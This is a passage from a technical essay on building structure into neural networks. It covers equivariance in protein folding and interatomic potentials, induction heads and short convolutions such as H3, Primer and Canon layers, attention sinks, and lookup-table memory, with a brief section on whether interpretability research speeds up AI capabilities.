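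The structure module gives each residue i a frame, which consists of a position t_i and an orientation R_i. A point p in the residue's own coordinates lies at T_i(p) = R_i p + t_i in the shared coordinates. Invariant point attention adds such points to the usual queries, keys and values. Leaving out constants and the contribution of the pair table, the score between residues i and j is

q_i · k_j − ‖T_i(q′_i) − T_j(k′_j)‖²,

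where q′ and k′ are the added points. Residues whose points lie close together in space therefore attend to each other more. The module averages the value points v′ and converts the result back to the residue's own coordinates:

T_i⁻¹(Σ_j a_ij T_j(v′_j)).

Rotating the whole protein by g changes every T_i to gT_i. The distances in the score stay the same, and the inverse cancels g in the average, so the output is invariant. The module uses this output to compute a small movement for each frame, expressed in the frame's own coordinates. The movement therefore rotates with the protein, and the complete update is equivariant.

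In CASP14, a blind test on newly solved structures, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms. But AlphaFold 2 introduced many new components together, so its score doesn't show how much rotational symmetry contributed.

AlphaFold 3 also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules, which are not made of amino acids and do not fit AlphaFold 2's frames easily. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. During training, this module predicts the true atom coordinates from ones with random noise added. To generate a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. It works on raw coordinates with no equivariant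 processing, and random rotations and translations of those coordinates expose it to every orientation.

Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's architecture required neither invariance nor equivariance, so they omitted both "to simplify the machine learning architecture". They had already noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly. AlphaFold 3 predicted single proteins more accurately than the latest version of AlphaFold-Multimer, a descendant of AlphaFold 2, but so much else had changed that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing equivariance.

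According to a 2024 review, *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, AlphaFold 3's structure module drops almost everything that people believed had made AlphaFold 2 successful. Abramson and colleagues removed the built-in rotational symmetry, but they changed the trunk much less and kept its geometric structure. It still has 48 blocks that update the pair table using triangles of residues. The network uses what it has computed about pairs ik and kj to revise pair ij, since the three distances must fit together in space.

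### SimpleFold

At Apple, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, removed the triangle updates and the pair table as well. Their network consists of general-purpose transformer layers and has up to 3 billion parameters. It learns to turn noise ε into a structure x by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes the two,

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε,

with t between 0 and 1, and the network predicts the direction x − ε. Random rotations of the target structures teach it the symmetry.

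The table gives mean TM-scores, which measure how well the overall shape matches the experimental one (1 is perfect), on two standard test sets.

| Model | Extra input besides the sequence | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Related sequences | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Related sequences | 0.864 | 0.802 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
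| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Protein language model | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison for SimpleFold because it has an equivariant structure module but, like SimpleFold, gets its information about evolution from a language model trained on protein sequences. SimpleFold scores slightly lower on the easier test set and slightly higher on the harder one, although their median scores on the harder set are the same (0.792). AlphaFold 2 scores well above both on CASP14, though its use of related sequences may explain much of that lead.

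SimpleFold's training data weaken the claim that it did without the structured designs. Only about 160,000 of its nearly 9 million training structures came from experiments. The rest were predictions, mainly from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The plain network thus learned largely from the outputs of equivariant ones, so its success doesn't show that it could have reached the same accuracy from the experimental data alone. SimpleFold's design also keeps some prior knowledge. The network groups atoms into residues, and one of its two loss terms compares interatomic distances, which don't change under rotation.

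Protein folding is also a weak test of equivariance, because the input sequence has no orientation and every rotation of the correct structure is equally valid. A network whose predicted shape varies slightly with the orientation of the starting noise can still produce an acceptable shape every time.

### Equivariance at matched compute

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulations of solid objects falling and colliding. Each scene contained 3 to 10 objects, with surfaces made of about 5,500 triangles in total. The networks received the scene at two moments and predicted the position of every triangle corner at a third. This task has exact symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

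Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant design that some of them had developed. Its layers carry 16-number objects that can represent points, directions and rotations, and otherwise it follows the transformer plan closely. They trained both at budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, with several model sizes at each budget. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of triangles processed in training, the test losses approximately followed

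L_plain = 1.27/N^0.909 + 0.202/D^0.379

L_equivariant = 0.000282/N^0.348 + 469/D^0.734.

The equivariant network does about ten times as much arithmetic per weight, so it should be smaller at the same budget. The formulas put the best size for the plain network at roughly 250,000 weights for the smallest budget and 1.9 million for the largest. For the equivariant network, they give roughly 4,000 and 430,000. Choosing the best size at each compute budget C gives

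L_plain = 1.03/C^0.268 and L_equivariant = 0.14/C^0.236.

The equivariant network's loss was about half the plain network's throughout the range. These formulas imply that the plain network needs about twenty times as much compute to match the smallest equivariant runs, and a little over ten times as much to match equivariant runs of 10^18 operations. This decline is uncertain because the exponents, 0.268 and 0.236, agree within their margins of error. Even so, the advantage shrinks far more slowly than ConViT's did.

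Brehmer and colleagues fixed compute at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. Without random rotations to augment the data, the plain network fell further behind the equivariant network as examples became scarcer. With augmentation and thousands of passes through a small data set, it did as well as the equivariant network. But when every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Random rotations can make up for a shortage of examples, but the plain network still needs computation to learn the symmetry.

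The compute result counts arithmetic operations, but two networks with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant code was particularly slow because it consisted of many small operations, which use a graphics chip poorly. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the advantage. Some of the equivariant design's lead may also come from operations that happen to suit moving solid bodies, and the study covers only one task.

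### Potentials with and without built-in symmetry

Chemists simulate molecules by computing the forces on the atoms, moving the atoms a tiny distance, and repeating this thousands or millions of times. Density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method, gives accurate forces, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Interatomic potentials are a faster substitute, and many recent ones are neural networks trained on the results of such calculations. The direction of the forces they predict matters at every step of the simulation, unlike the direction of the output in protein folding.

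*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai et al., 2025) trained a transformer with 1 billion parameters on raw atom coordinates, using random rotations. It compared this model with eSEN, an equivariant network with 6 million parameters, at roughly equal training compute and on the same 4 million structures. Meta's UMA models instead extend eSEN and keep its symmetry. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba et al., 2025) trained them on about 500 million structures, and a March 2026 update added UMA-S-1.2. The errors below are for molecules with compositions absent from training.

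| Model | Rotational symmetry | Training structures | Energy error (meV) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | Learned | 4 million | 118.0 | 18.4 |
| eSEN, small | Built in | 4 million | 129.8 | 13.0 |
| UMA-S-1.2 | Built in | About 500 million | 44.2 | 7.6 |
| UMA-M-1.1 | Built in | About 500 million | 59.9 | 5.4 |

Only the first two rows are a matched comparison. The plain transformer's energy error is 9% lower and its force error 41% higher, so "competitive" describes its accuracy on energies better than on forces. UMA has lower errors but used far more data and compute, so its results show that an equivariant design can scale but don't establish that it would beat a plain one given the same resources.

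The plain transformer had learned a close approximation of the symmetry. Kreiman and colleagues compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with the rotated forces for the original. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means identical directions and 0.99 means an angle of about 8 degrees. In simulations of ten molecules, the transformer's distribution of distances between atoms was also closer to that of an earlier UMA model than the distributions from either version of eSEN were. Because the UMA model is also a neural network, this test did not compare the simulations with experimental data.

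The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotational symmetry, because eSEN also restricts message passing to atoms within a fixed distance of each other, while the transformer has no such limit. The limit is an approximation, since electric forces act over long distances. Removing it could therefore help even if removing the symmetry hurts.

The plain transformer took 17.2 milliseconds to process a system of 100 atoms, compared with 26.3 for eSEN, despite having over 150 times as many parameters. Its large dense multiplications suit current chips. But the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of atoms, so this lead should shrink for larger systems unless researchers split them into pieces, as Kreiman and colleagues suggest. UMA-S can fit more than 100,000 atoms on one 80-gigabyte chip. Speed per step can also be misleading, because some simulations don't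 finish. *UniFFBench* (2025), which tests potentials against experimental measurements, reports that the models' speeds per step differ by a factor of 4, but that their practical efficiency differs by a factor of more than 53 when completion rates are included.

Equivariance alone does not guarantee energy conservation, which is a separate piece of structure. In a simulated molecule cut off from its surroundings, total energy should stay constant, which requires the forces to be the gradient of a single energy function. For example, the force (−y, x) in a plane is equivariant under rotation, but it pushes a particle in circles around the origin and adds energy on each lap. UMA-L, the largest UMA model, is equivariant but predicts forces directly, so it does not conserve energy. The small and medium models do. Wood and colleagues first trained them to predict forces directly, which takes less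 compute, and then fine-tuned them to compute forces from the gradient of the energy.

The same remedy worked for the plain transformer, whose energy drifted substantially when it predicted forces directly. After fine-tuning on energy gradients, it conserved energy accurately in simulations of five molecules, though this training was less stable. Designers can therefore enforce energy conservation in a model while using data augmentation to teach it rotational symmetry.

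### Why designers drop a structure that is true

The symmetry itself doesn't reduce accuracy, so the reasons for dropping it must lie in how designers implement it. The best-documented reason is speed on hardware, given the slow equivariant code in the collision study and the speed of Kreiman's transformer. This disadvantage isn't permanent. UMA-S ran 16 predictions per second on 1,000 atoms with its original software, and the March 2026 release runs 24, mostly because of better code that also speeds up the earlier models.

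Rotations are also unusually easy to teach by example. Rotating a molecule takes almost no computation, the correct answer for the rotated copy is known exactly, and there is no limit to the number of copies. Most of what people know about a task can't be used to generate examples this way. Kreiman's transformer learned to follow the symmetry closely in about 70 passes through its 4 million structures, far fewer than the thousands of passes that Brehmer and colleagues made through their small data sets.

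The evidence that equivariant networks are harder to optimise is weaker. Some researchers believe they are, but Brehmer and colleagues knew of little systematic study. d'Ascoli and colleagues improved convolutional networks by removing the convolutional constraint, which shows that a constraint can obstruct training in its later stages. But convolution's assumption is only approximately true, so this result may not apply to rotational symmetry. In AlphaFold 2, the difficulty came from components that accompanied the symmetry, such as frames designed for amino acids and carefully tuned penalties for impossible bonds. Abramson and colleagues removed all of these at once by switching to diffusion on raw coordinates.

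These reasons matter more in protein folding, where a small error in orientation is harmless, than in simulation, where force errors can accumulate over millions of steps. This is consistent with developers' choices so far, since AlphaFold's designers dropped equivariance and Meta kept it for UMA.

### Which design is easier to read

When a molecule is rotated, every quantity in an equivariant layer is guaranteed either to stay fixed or to rotate with it. This holds for all inputs, including molecules unlike any in the training data. A plain transformer with an average similarity of 0.99 on test molecules could still make a large error on an unusual one. But the equivariance guarantee isn't enough to identify what a quantity means, so a vector inside the network might represent a force, the direction of a bond or something nobody has a name for.

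Being able to draw a model's intermediate structures doesn't depend on equivariance. AlphaFold 2's frames are positions that a person can draw, which makes it look easier to interpret, but AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold, which are not equivariant, also produce atom coordinates at every denoising step. Jumper and colleagues followed AlphaFold 2's predictions through the 48 blocks of its trunk. They found that the prediction for one test protein reached the correct structure early, while the prediction for another changed several times and needed nearly all the blocks.

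Kreiman and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to interpret any of these networks, plotting the plain transformer's attention weights against the distance between atoms. Attention fell roughly as 1/r² in early layers, like the electric force between two charges, and roughly as 1/r in later layers, like their potential energy. In the early layers, it dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of other models set a fixed distance cutoff. Some heads followed rules that would be hard to guess in advance, such as attending almost entirely to the nearest atom or attending more to distant atoms than to near ones.

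Kreiman and colleagues then trained small transformers on artificial energies proportional to 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴, so that they knew the correct exponent. The exponent they read from the attention weights rose with the true one, and came closer to it with more data and larger models. This supports a connection between attention and the physical law, but attention is only part of the computation. They did not change the attention weights to see whether the predicted forces changed accordingly, and they did not study eSEN in a comparable way. Neither design has yet proved easier to interpret.

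## Attention heads that copy the previous token or do nothing

Physicists knew about the rotational symmetry of molecules before anyone trained a network on atoms, but designers can also find structure to build in by studying networks that already work. In many transformers, some attention heads end up either copying information from the previous token or doing nothing. Attention uses more computation than this copying needs and is an awkward way to do nothing, so designers have added parts that handle both jobs with less computation.

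### Completing A B … A

If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, B is a reasonable guess for the next token when A appears again. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, the name "Dursleys" takes several tokens, and a model can predict its later appearances by repeating the first one. But if "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" twice, the same rule makes "Mrs Potter" harder to predict. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that a model got better at predicting the repeated name and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" during the same short stretch of early training.

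A single head in the first layer has no good way to apply this rule. Its score q_i · k_j depends only on the tokens at the two positions. At the second A, the head can easily attend to the first A, because the tokens match. But the vector at the first A contains nothing about B, because each vector in a language model contains information only from its own position and earlier ones. The head would have to attend to B instead, but B's key doesn't show that A came before it.

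Two layers solve the problem. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about A into the vector at B. The key at B in the second layer can therefore include "A came just before", which matches the query from the second A. A head in the second layer then attends to B and raises B's probability as the next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found this pair of heads in small attention-only transformers and called the second one an induction head. The mechanism works for any A and B, including random tokens in an order the model has never seen.

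A one-layer model of the same kind has to rely on cruder rules. A head attends from the current token to an earlier one and raises the probability of certain next tokens. Where the head attends is determined separately from how the attended token affects the prediction, so the head cannot handle the current, earlier and next tokens jointly. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

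One layer can be enough if the transformer is wide enough to gather most of the text into one vector, from which the fully connected part extracts the relevant information. This is wasteful, though. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) found that to recall tokens from a sequence of 500, a one-layer transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers, while a two-layer one succeeded with 16.

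The two-layer solution also wastes computation. To copy from the previous token, a head at position 1,000 computes 1,000 scores and then puts nearly all its weight on position 999, even though a designer could have specified that position in advance.

### The smeared-key test

Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. Across dozens of models, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for roughly the first 2.5 billion training tokens, then rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. Induction heads formed during this rise. One-layer models never formed induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

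Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They gave each head one extra trainable number α, and replaced every key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where σ squeezes α into the range from 0 to 1. For a worked example, suppose σ(α) is 0.2, the keys of different tokens have nothing in common, and a full match between a query and a key scores 10. At the second A, the head has a query that matches A. B's key is now 80% the key of A, so B scores 8. The first A keeps only 20% of its own key and scores 2. The attention formula exponentiates these scores, which gives B about 400 times as much weight as the first A. One layer is enough.

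With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without them. If induction heads had merely accompanied some other change, making induction easier should have made no difference. The test does not fully isolate induction, though, because information about the previous token could also help a head in other ways. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may also matter. Their strongest evidence comes from ablations in small attention-only models, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models.

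Unlike most of the built-in structure in the earlier cases, such as convolution and rotational symmetry, smeared keys don't rule out any solutions, because training can push σ(α) to 1 and recover the ordinary head. If it does, a false assumption about previous tokens would only add some arithmetic, whereas a false assumption in the two-weight network left an error that no amount of data could remove. But training doesn't always recover from a built-in assumption, as ConViT showed when its convolutional start needed a gate to keep it from hurting later training.

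### The same part, found by search

Three months before Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, a team at Google found a similar part without looking inside any network. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes the team's evolutionary search over the low-level program that defines a transformer's layer. The search went through about 25,000 candidates, mutating programs, giving each one a fixed training budget, and keeping those that predicted text best. The team started it from copies of the ordinary transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length could not train for more than five minutes.

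Two changes accounted for most of the winner's advantage. The first squared the output of the bent function in the fully connected part. The second added a short convolution after the queries, keys and values of every head. For the keys, it computes

k′_t = w₀ ⊙ k_t + w₁ ⊙ k_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ k_(t−2),

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, so that each entry of a key has its own three weights. If w₁ is large and the others are small, this is a smeared key. Wider convolutions did not help, and in several cases they hurt.

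So and colleagues report that at 500 million parameters, Primer matched a standard transformer called T5 with 4.2 times less compute. At 1.9 billion, it needed a third of the compute of a GPT-3-style transformer. They tested sizes from 20 million parameters upwards and found that the savings grew with the training budget. But these figures are for Primer as a whole, and the squared function was the more effective of the two changes. The runs also used each codebase's default settings, so they show that Primer works without extra tuning, but not how it would compare with a carefully tuned transformer.

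### H3 and the shift operation

Designers who wanted to replace attention needed the previous token even more. A state space model reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size,

x_i = F x_(i−1) + G u_i,

where u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the memory, and F and G are matrices. The cost of a new token therefore doesn't grow with the length of the text, as it does with attention. But these models were clearly worse at language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, set out to learn why. They used two small tests, and cited Olsson and colleagues for the argument that skills like these account for most in-context learning. In the induction test, a special symbol appears once in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the sequence consists of pairs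 such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", and the model must give the partner of the final letter.

Their new layer, H3, has two memories. In the first, F is a shift matrix that turns [a, b, c] into [0, a, b]. New inputs enter at the front, so this memory always holds the last few inputs. The second memory keeps what it receives for the rest of the text. The layer computes

Q ⊙ store(shift(K) ⊙ V),

where Q, K and V play the roles of queries, keys and values. When the layer reaches B, the shifted key comes from A and the value comes from B. Their product goes into the long-term memory. When A appears again, its query matches the stored key and releases B. The shift thus does the work of the previous-token head.

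The table compares H3 with two earlier state space models. The first two columns of scores come from two-layer networks. The last column shows perplexity (lower is better) for networks of about 125 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
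| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, so the two tests had measured abilities that matter for ordinary text. Without attention, H3 leads Gated State Spaces by 3.0 points of perplexity, but the lead falls to 0.2 when both have two attention layers (last two rows). An induction head needs two attention layers, so the built-in shift seems to have mainly provided what those layers could provide themselves. Fu and colleagues then trained versions of H3 with attention layers at up to 2.7 billion parameters. These had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast.

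Later models kept the short memory in the form of a convolution over neighbouring tokens. They include Mamba, a state space model in which the current token affects how much the memory keeps and takes in, and gated linear attention, or GLA. The equations of GLA show the need for it clearly. GLA keeps a matrix S and computes

S_t = S_(t−1) Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ, output = S_t q_t,

where α_t controls how fast old content fades. At token B, a plain GLA layer stores the value of B with the key of B, so a later query for A does not retrieve it. If a convolution replaces the key of B with something close to the key of A, the layer stores v_B k_Aᵀ instead. Multiplying this by the query q_A gives v_B (k_A · q_A), which is B's value.

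When Allen-Zhu removed the convolution from Mamba2, its performance fell to about the level of GLA without a convolution, both on artificial tasks and in ordinary language training. Much of Mamba2's advantage over plain linear attention therefore came from the convolution, which descriptions of Mamba2 usually treat as a detail.

The shift supplies only half of induction, though. The model must also find the right place far back in the text, and H3's tests used sequences of only 20 or 30 tokens. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models of up to 8 billion parameters the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated text, and then asked for one of the years. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, transformers answered at least 99.5% of the questions correctly. Mamba2 and two relatives of GLA scored between 72% and 98%, and at 2,000 tokens none of them exceeded about 73%.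 These models had ample memory for five names and years, so the difficulty is in learning what to keep.

### Canon layers

Primer and H3 apply the convolution only inside the attention layer or its replacement. Allen-Zhu proposed adding it throughout the network and called the result Canon layers, after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at a delay. A Canon layer computes

h′_t = h_t + w₀ ⊙ h_t + w₁ ⊙ h_(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h_(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h_(t−3).

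Each transformer block can have four of these layers: one before attention, one on the queries, keys and values, one before the fully connected part, and one inside it. If a layer's weights are zero, it passes h_t through unchanged.

He first tested them on artificial tasks with networks of up to 12 layers. In the task for reasoning depth, the text lists links from one item to the next, and the model must follow k links from a starting item without writing down the intermediate steps. A plain transformer trained on chains of up to eight links scored near zero on chains of four, but with Canon layers it scored above 50% on chains of eight.

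The ablations show which parts of the design matter:

- Each of the four positions helped alone, and the gains added up. Canon layers outside attention did better than a convolution like Primer's inside it.
- Without the h_t term that passes the original vector through, training was slower and less stable.
- A nonlinear function after the convolution, which H3 and Mamba use, made no noticeable difference.
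- Fixed random weights also gave a large gain, so much of the benefit comes from having the connection at all.
- Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain.

The last result is hard to explain if Canon layers only replace previous-token heads. That replacement saves one attention layer, which isn't enough to double or quadruple the number of links a network follows. In some runs, networks with and without Canon layers learned single links at the same speed and differed only on longer chains. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that Canon layers help training. To follow a longer chain, the network must adjust what it computes at earlier tokens and in lower layers, and the local connections give the gradient a direct path to them. The learning curves fit this explanation but don't rule out others. The previous-token heads found in trained networks were a good reason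 to try the local connections, but replacing those heads explains only part of why the connections work.

On ordinary text, the gains were at first mostly undetectable because the experiments were too noisy. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for university research, changing only the random seed can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The later study therefore trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and the largest runs cost about $100,000 each. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, for transformers with and without Canon layers. The last two columns show how many fewer training tokens a Canon model needed to match the final MMLU accuracy of its counterpart without Canon layers.

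| Parameters and tokens | Plain transformer | With Canon | Tokens saved, transformer | Tokens saved, improved GLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 44.5% | 47.0% | 25% | 62% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 45.5% | 46.8% | 37% | not given |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 53.2% | 56.1% | 32% | 40% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 60.6% | 62.4% | 28% | 24% |

A saving of 28% means that the plain transformer needs about 1.39 times as many tokens. Canon layers add at most 0.15% to the parameters, and they lengthen a training step by 2.1% to 3.3% when the code merges them into neighbouring operations. After accounting for this overhead, the plain transformer needs about 1.35 times as much compute at 8 billion parameters. For transformers, the saving shows no clear trend with model size, unlike the gain from ConViT's convolutional start, which shrank steadily with more data. For GLA, the saving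 falls from 62% to 24% as model size increases. It is still unclear how Canon layers behave in commercial models, which train on many times more data.

Allen-Zhu also reduced the transformer's rotary position encoding, which tells attention how far apart two tokens are, to a quarter of its usual dimensions, so the saving can't be attributed to Canon layers alone. MMLU accuracy swings by 2 to 3 points between neighbouring checkpoints, which makes any estimate of when a model reaches a given accuracy rough. Allen-Zhu invented Canon layers and ran the comparison himself, though he tuned the learning rate of every model and published the code and results. His plain transformer scored 2.5 points above one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, so the baseline was not weak. In all four settings, the worst Canon run had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the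 best plain run. Two much larger open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since added short convolutions. Their designers evidently expect a benefit at that size, but adoption doesn't demonstrate one as a matched comparison would.

Canon layers also narrowed the gap between two models that replace attention, GLA and Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet adds a rule to GLA that corrects what the memory already holds for a key before storing more. In Allen-Zhu's improved versions of both, Gated DeltaNet led GLA at every size. With Canon layers in both, the lead shrank to 0.3 points or less on the benchmark average, and the two training curves nearly coincided. This suggests that the correction rule had mainly been helping the model use neighbouring tokens. Adding a simple part can thus give a clue to what a complicated part was doing, although similar scores don't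 prove that two networks compute the same thing inside.

Canon layers may make a single network harder to interpret. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between positions, so researchers trace that movement by looking at attention. Each Canon layer lets information travel another three tokens. In a network of 32 blocks with four Canon layers each, information could in principle travel 384 tokens without any head attending to an earlier position.

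### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It grew out of Andrej Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and took the equivalent of 45 minutes to train. The record was about 3 minutes by January 2025 and about 2 minutes 20 seconds by October. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains the later improvements and estimates how much time each one saved. Its writer made most of them as a hobby.

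One of these is the Smear Module. The author had noticed that several heads in a transformer often turn into previous-token heads, and built their job in at the bottom of the network. Before the first layer, each token's vector x_t becomes

x_t + λ σ(w · x̃_t) x_(t−1),

where x̃_t is the first 12 numbers of x_t, and training sets λ and w. The network can therefore let in more of the previous token after some words than after others. On average it learned to add 0.07 of the previous token's vector. The estimated saving is 1.5 seconds, or about 1% of the record time.

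This is far less than the 28% for Canon layers, but the two figures measure different things. The speedrun's target is a fixed loss for a tiny model, not accuracy on a knowledge test. The Smear Module also acts only once and reaches back a single token. In Allen-Zhu's ablation, Canon layers in the first block alone gave little of the benefit, so a small gain from one connection at the bottom is not surprising. The contest's advantage over most published comparisons is that many people have competed to tune the baseline. But the savings are rough estimates, and the author warns that not everything in the record will carry over to larger models. Entrants have since built in other structure, including a look-up table for pairs of neighbouring tokens.

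### Heads with nothing to do

An induction head has nothing useful to copy when the current token is new to the text. But it can't give every position zero weight, because the attention formula makes the weights add up to one. If three positions all have a score of 0, each gets a weight of a third, and the head adds the average of their values to the current vector whether or not that helps.

Trained transformers often get around this by using the first token as an attention sink, a place to put weight that the head doesn't need elsewhere. The first token suits this job because every later position can attend to it. Suppose the head gives it a score of 3 while the other three positions stay at 0. Its weight is then

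e³ / (e³ + 3) = 20.1 / 23.1 ≈ 87%,

and the others share the remaining 13%. If training has also made the value at the first token close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about 13% of what it was.

The sink shares attention weight with every other position, so it is fragile in long texts. Against 1,000 positions with a score of 0, a sink score of 3 receives only 2% of the weight. Getting back to 87% takes a score of about 8.8. A sink also fails if the model can no longer attend to the token it relies on. Some models save computation by limiting attention to a fixed distance, which can put the first token out of range. The speedrun's entrants changed how they split their training documents partly to keep that token in range.

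A learned sink gives the head the same escape without using a real token. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which it released in 2025, add a trainable number for each head to the bottom of the attention formula. With s for the sink's score and Z for the sum of the exponentials of the ordinary scores, the head's output becomes

Σ_j exp(score_j) v_j / (Z + e^s) = [Z / (Z + e^s)] × ordinary output.

The factor in square brackets lies between 0 and 1. It is small when no position matches the query well, which is usually when the head's output should be close to zero.

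Another solution puts a gate on the head's output. The speedrun's version multiplies the output by σ(w · x̃_t), using the first 12 numbers of the current token's vector, as the Smear Module does. w · x̃_t only has to be −1.9 to reduce the output to 13%, whatever the length of the text. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, this gate greatly reduced the use of the first token as a sink and saved about half a second. Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that gates in the same place also weakened attention sinks in much larger language models. The gate depends on the current token's vector, while the learned sink's factor depends on how well the earlier positions match.

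Both changes make attention easier to interpret. In an ordinary transformer, heavy attention to the first token could mean that the head is idle or that the first token matters, and a researcher has to inspect the values to find out. A gate near zero shows directly that the head contributes almost nothing at that token, though researchers still have to work out what the head does when the gate is open.

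### Did interpretability speed up capabilities?

H3 set off an argument among AI safety researchers. Many of them study the insides of networks hoping to make AI safer, and some had worried that this knowledge would also help people build more powerful systems. H3 looked like the first real example. Its designers cited Anthropic's work on induction heads, used tests based on it, and designed a layer to pass them. Those who took the example seriously added that capabilities are easier to improve than safety and have more people working on them, so a general discovery about transformers will mostly help capabilities.

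Sceptics doubted that H3 owed much to interpretability. Researchers had tested models on small artificial tasks long before H3, and its recall test comes from older work. The sceptics also expected the gain to disappear at scale, as it had for most attempts to add structure to networks. One sceptic named attention, residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalisation as the main exceptions. When Mamba matched transformers on training efficiency a year later, that sceptic conceded that the argument about scale had become much weaker, but still gave interpretability little of the credit.

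Later evidence supports both judgements. The large open model Falcon-H1 combines Mamba2 layers with attention, and Qwen3-Next does the same with Gated DeltaNet, so such designs did survive at scale. But Primer's search had found a short convolution over keys in 2021, before anyone had published an account of induction heads. Language models would probably have acquired the short convolution without interpretability research, though perhaps later and in fewer places. Interpretability did help to explain why it works, and Fu and colleagues learned from that explanation what their state space model lacked.

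The Smear Module is a clearer example of someone observing a mechanism in trained networks and then building it in. Some readers objected to the speedrun post as a whole, arguing that an AI safety forum should not help advance capabilities. The author replied that the leading laboratories were probably far ahead, and compared the worry to asking whether a school chemistry lesson will lead to nuclear weapons.

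## Look-up tables for common word sequences

Previous-token heads combine a token with its neighbour, and the early layers of a language model do much more of this when they piece together names and fixed phrases. Cheng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, take an example from interpretability research by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who took the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive layers and had a language model describe it. At the first two layers, the model described Wales, a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and only at layer 6 Diana herself.

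The network repeats this work every time the name comes up, although the result is always the same. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, therefore built in a table that can supply the result in one step. They called it Engram, but call it Deep Sparse Embedding in the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2026.

Tracing one name through one model is weak evidence for a new architecture. It also doesn't show that a network would make better use of the freed layers. Finding that out requires a training experiment.

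### From a phrase to a row

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in form, such as "Apple" and "apple". This shrinks DeepSeek's vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens by 23%.

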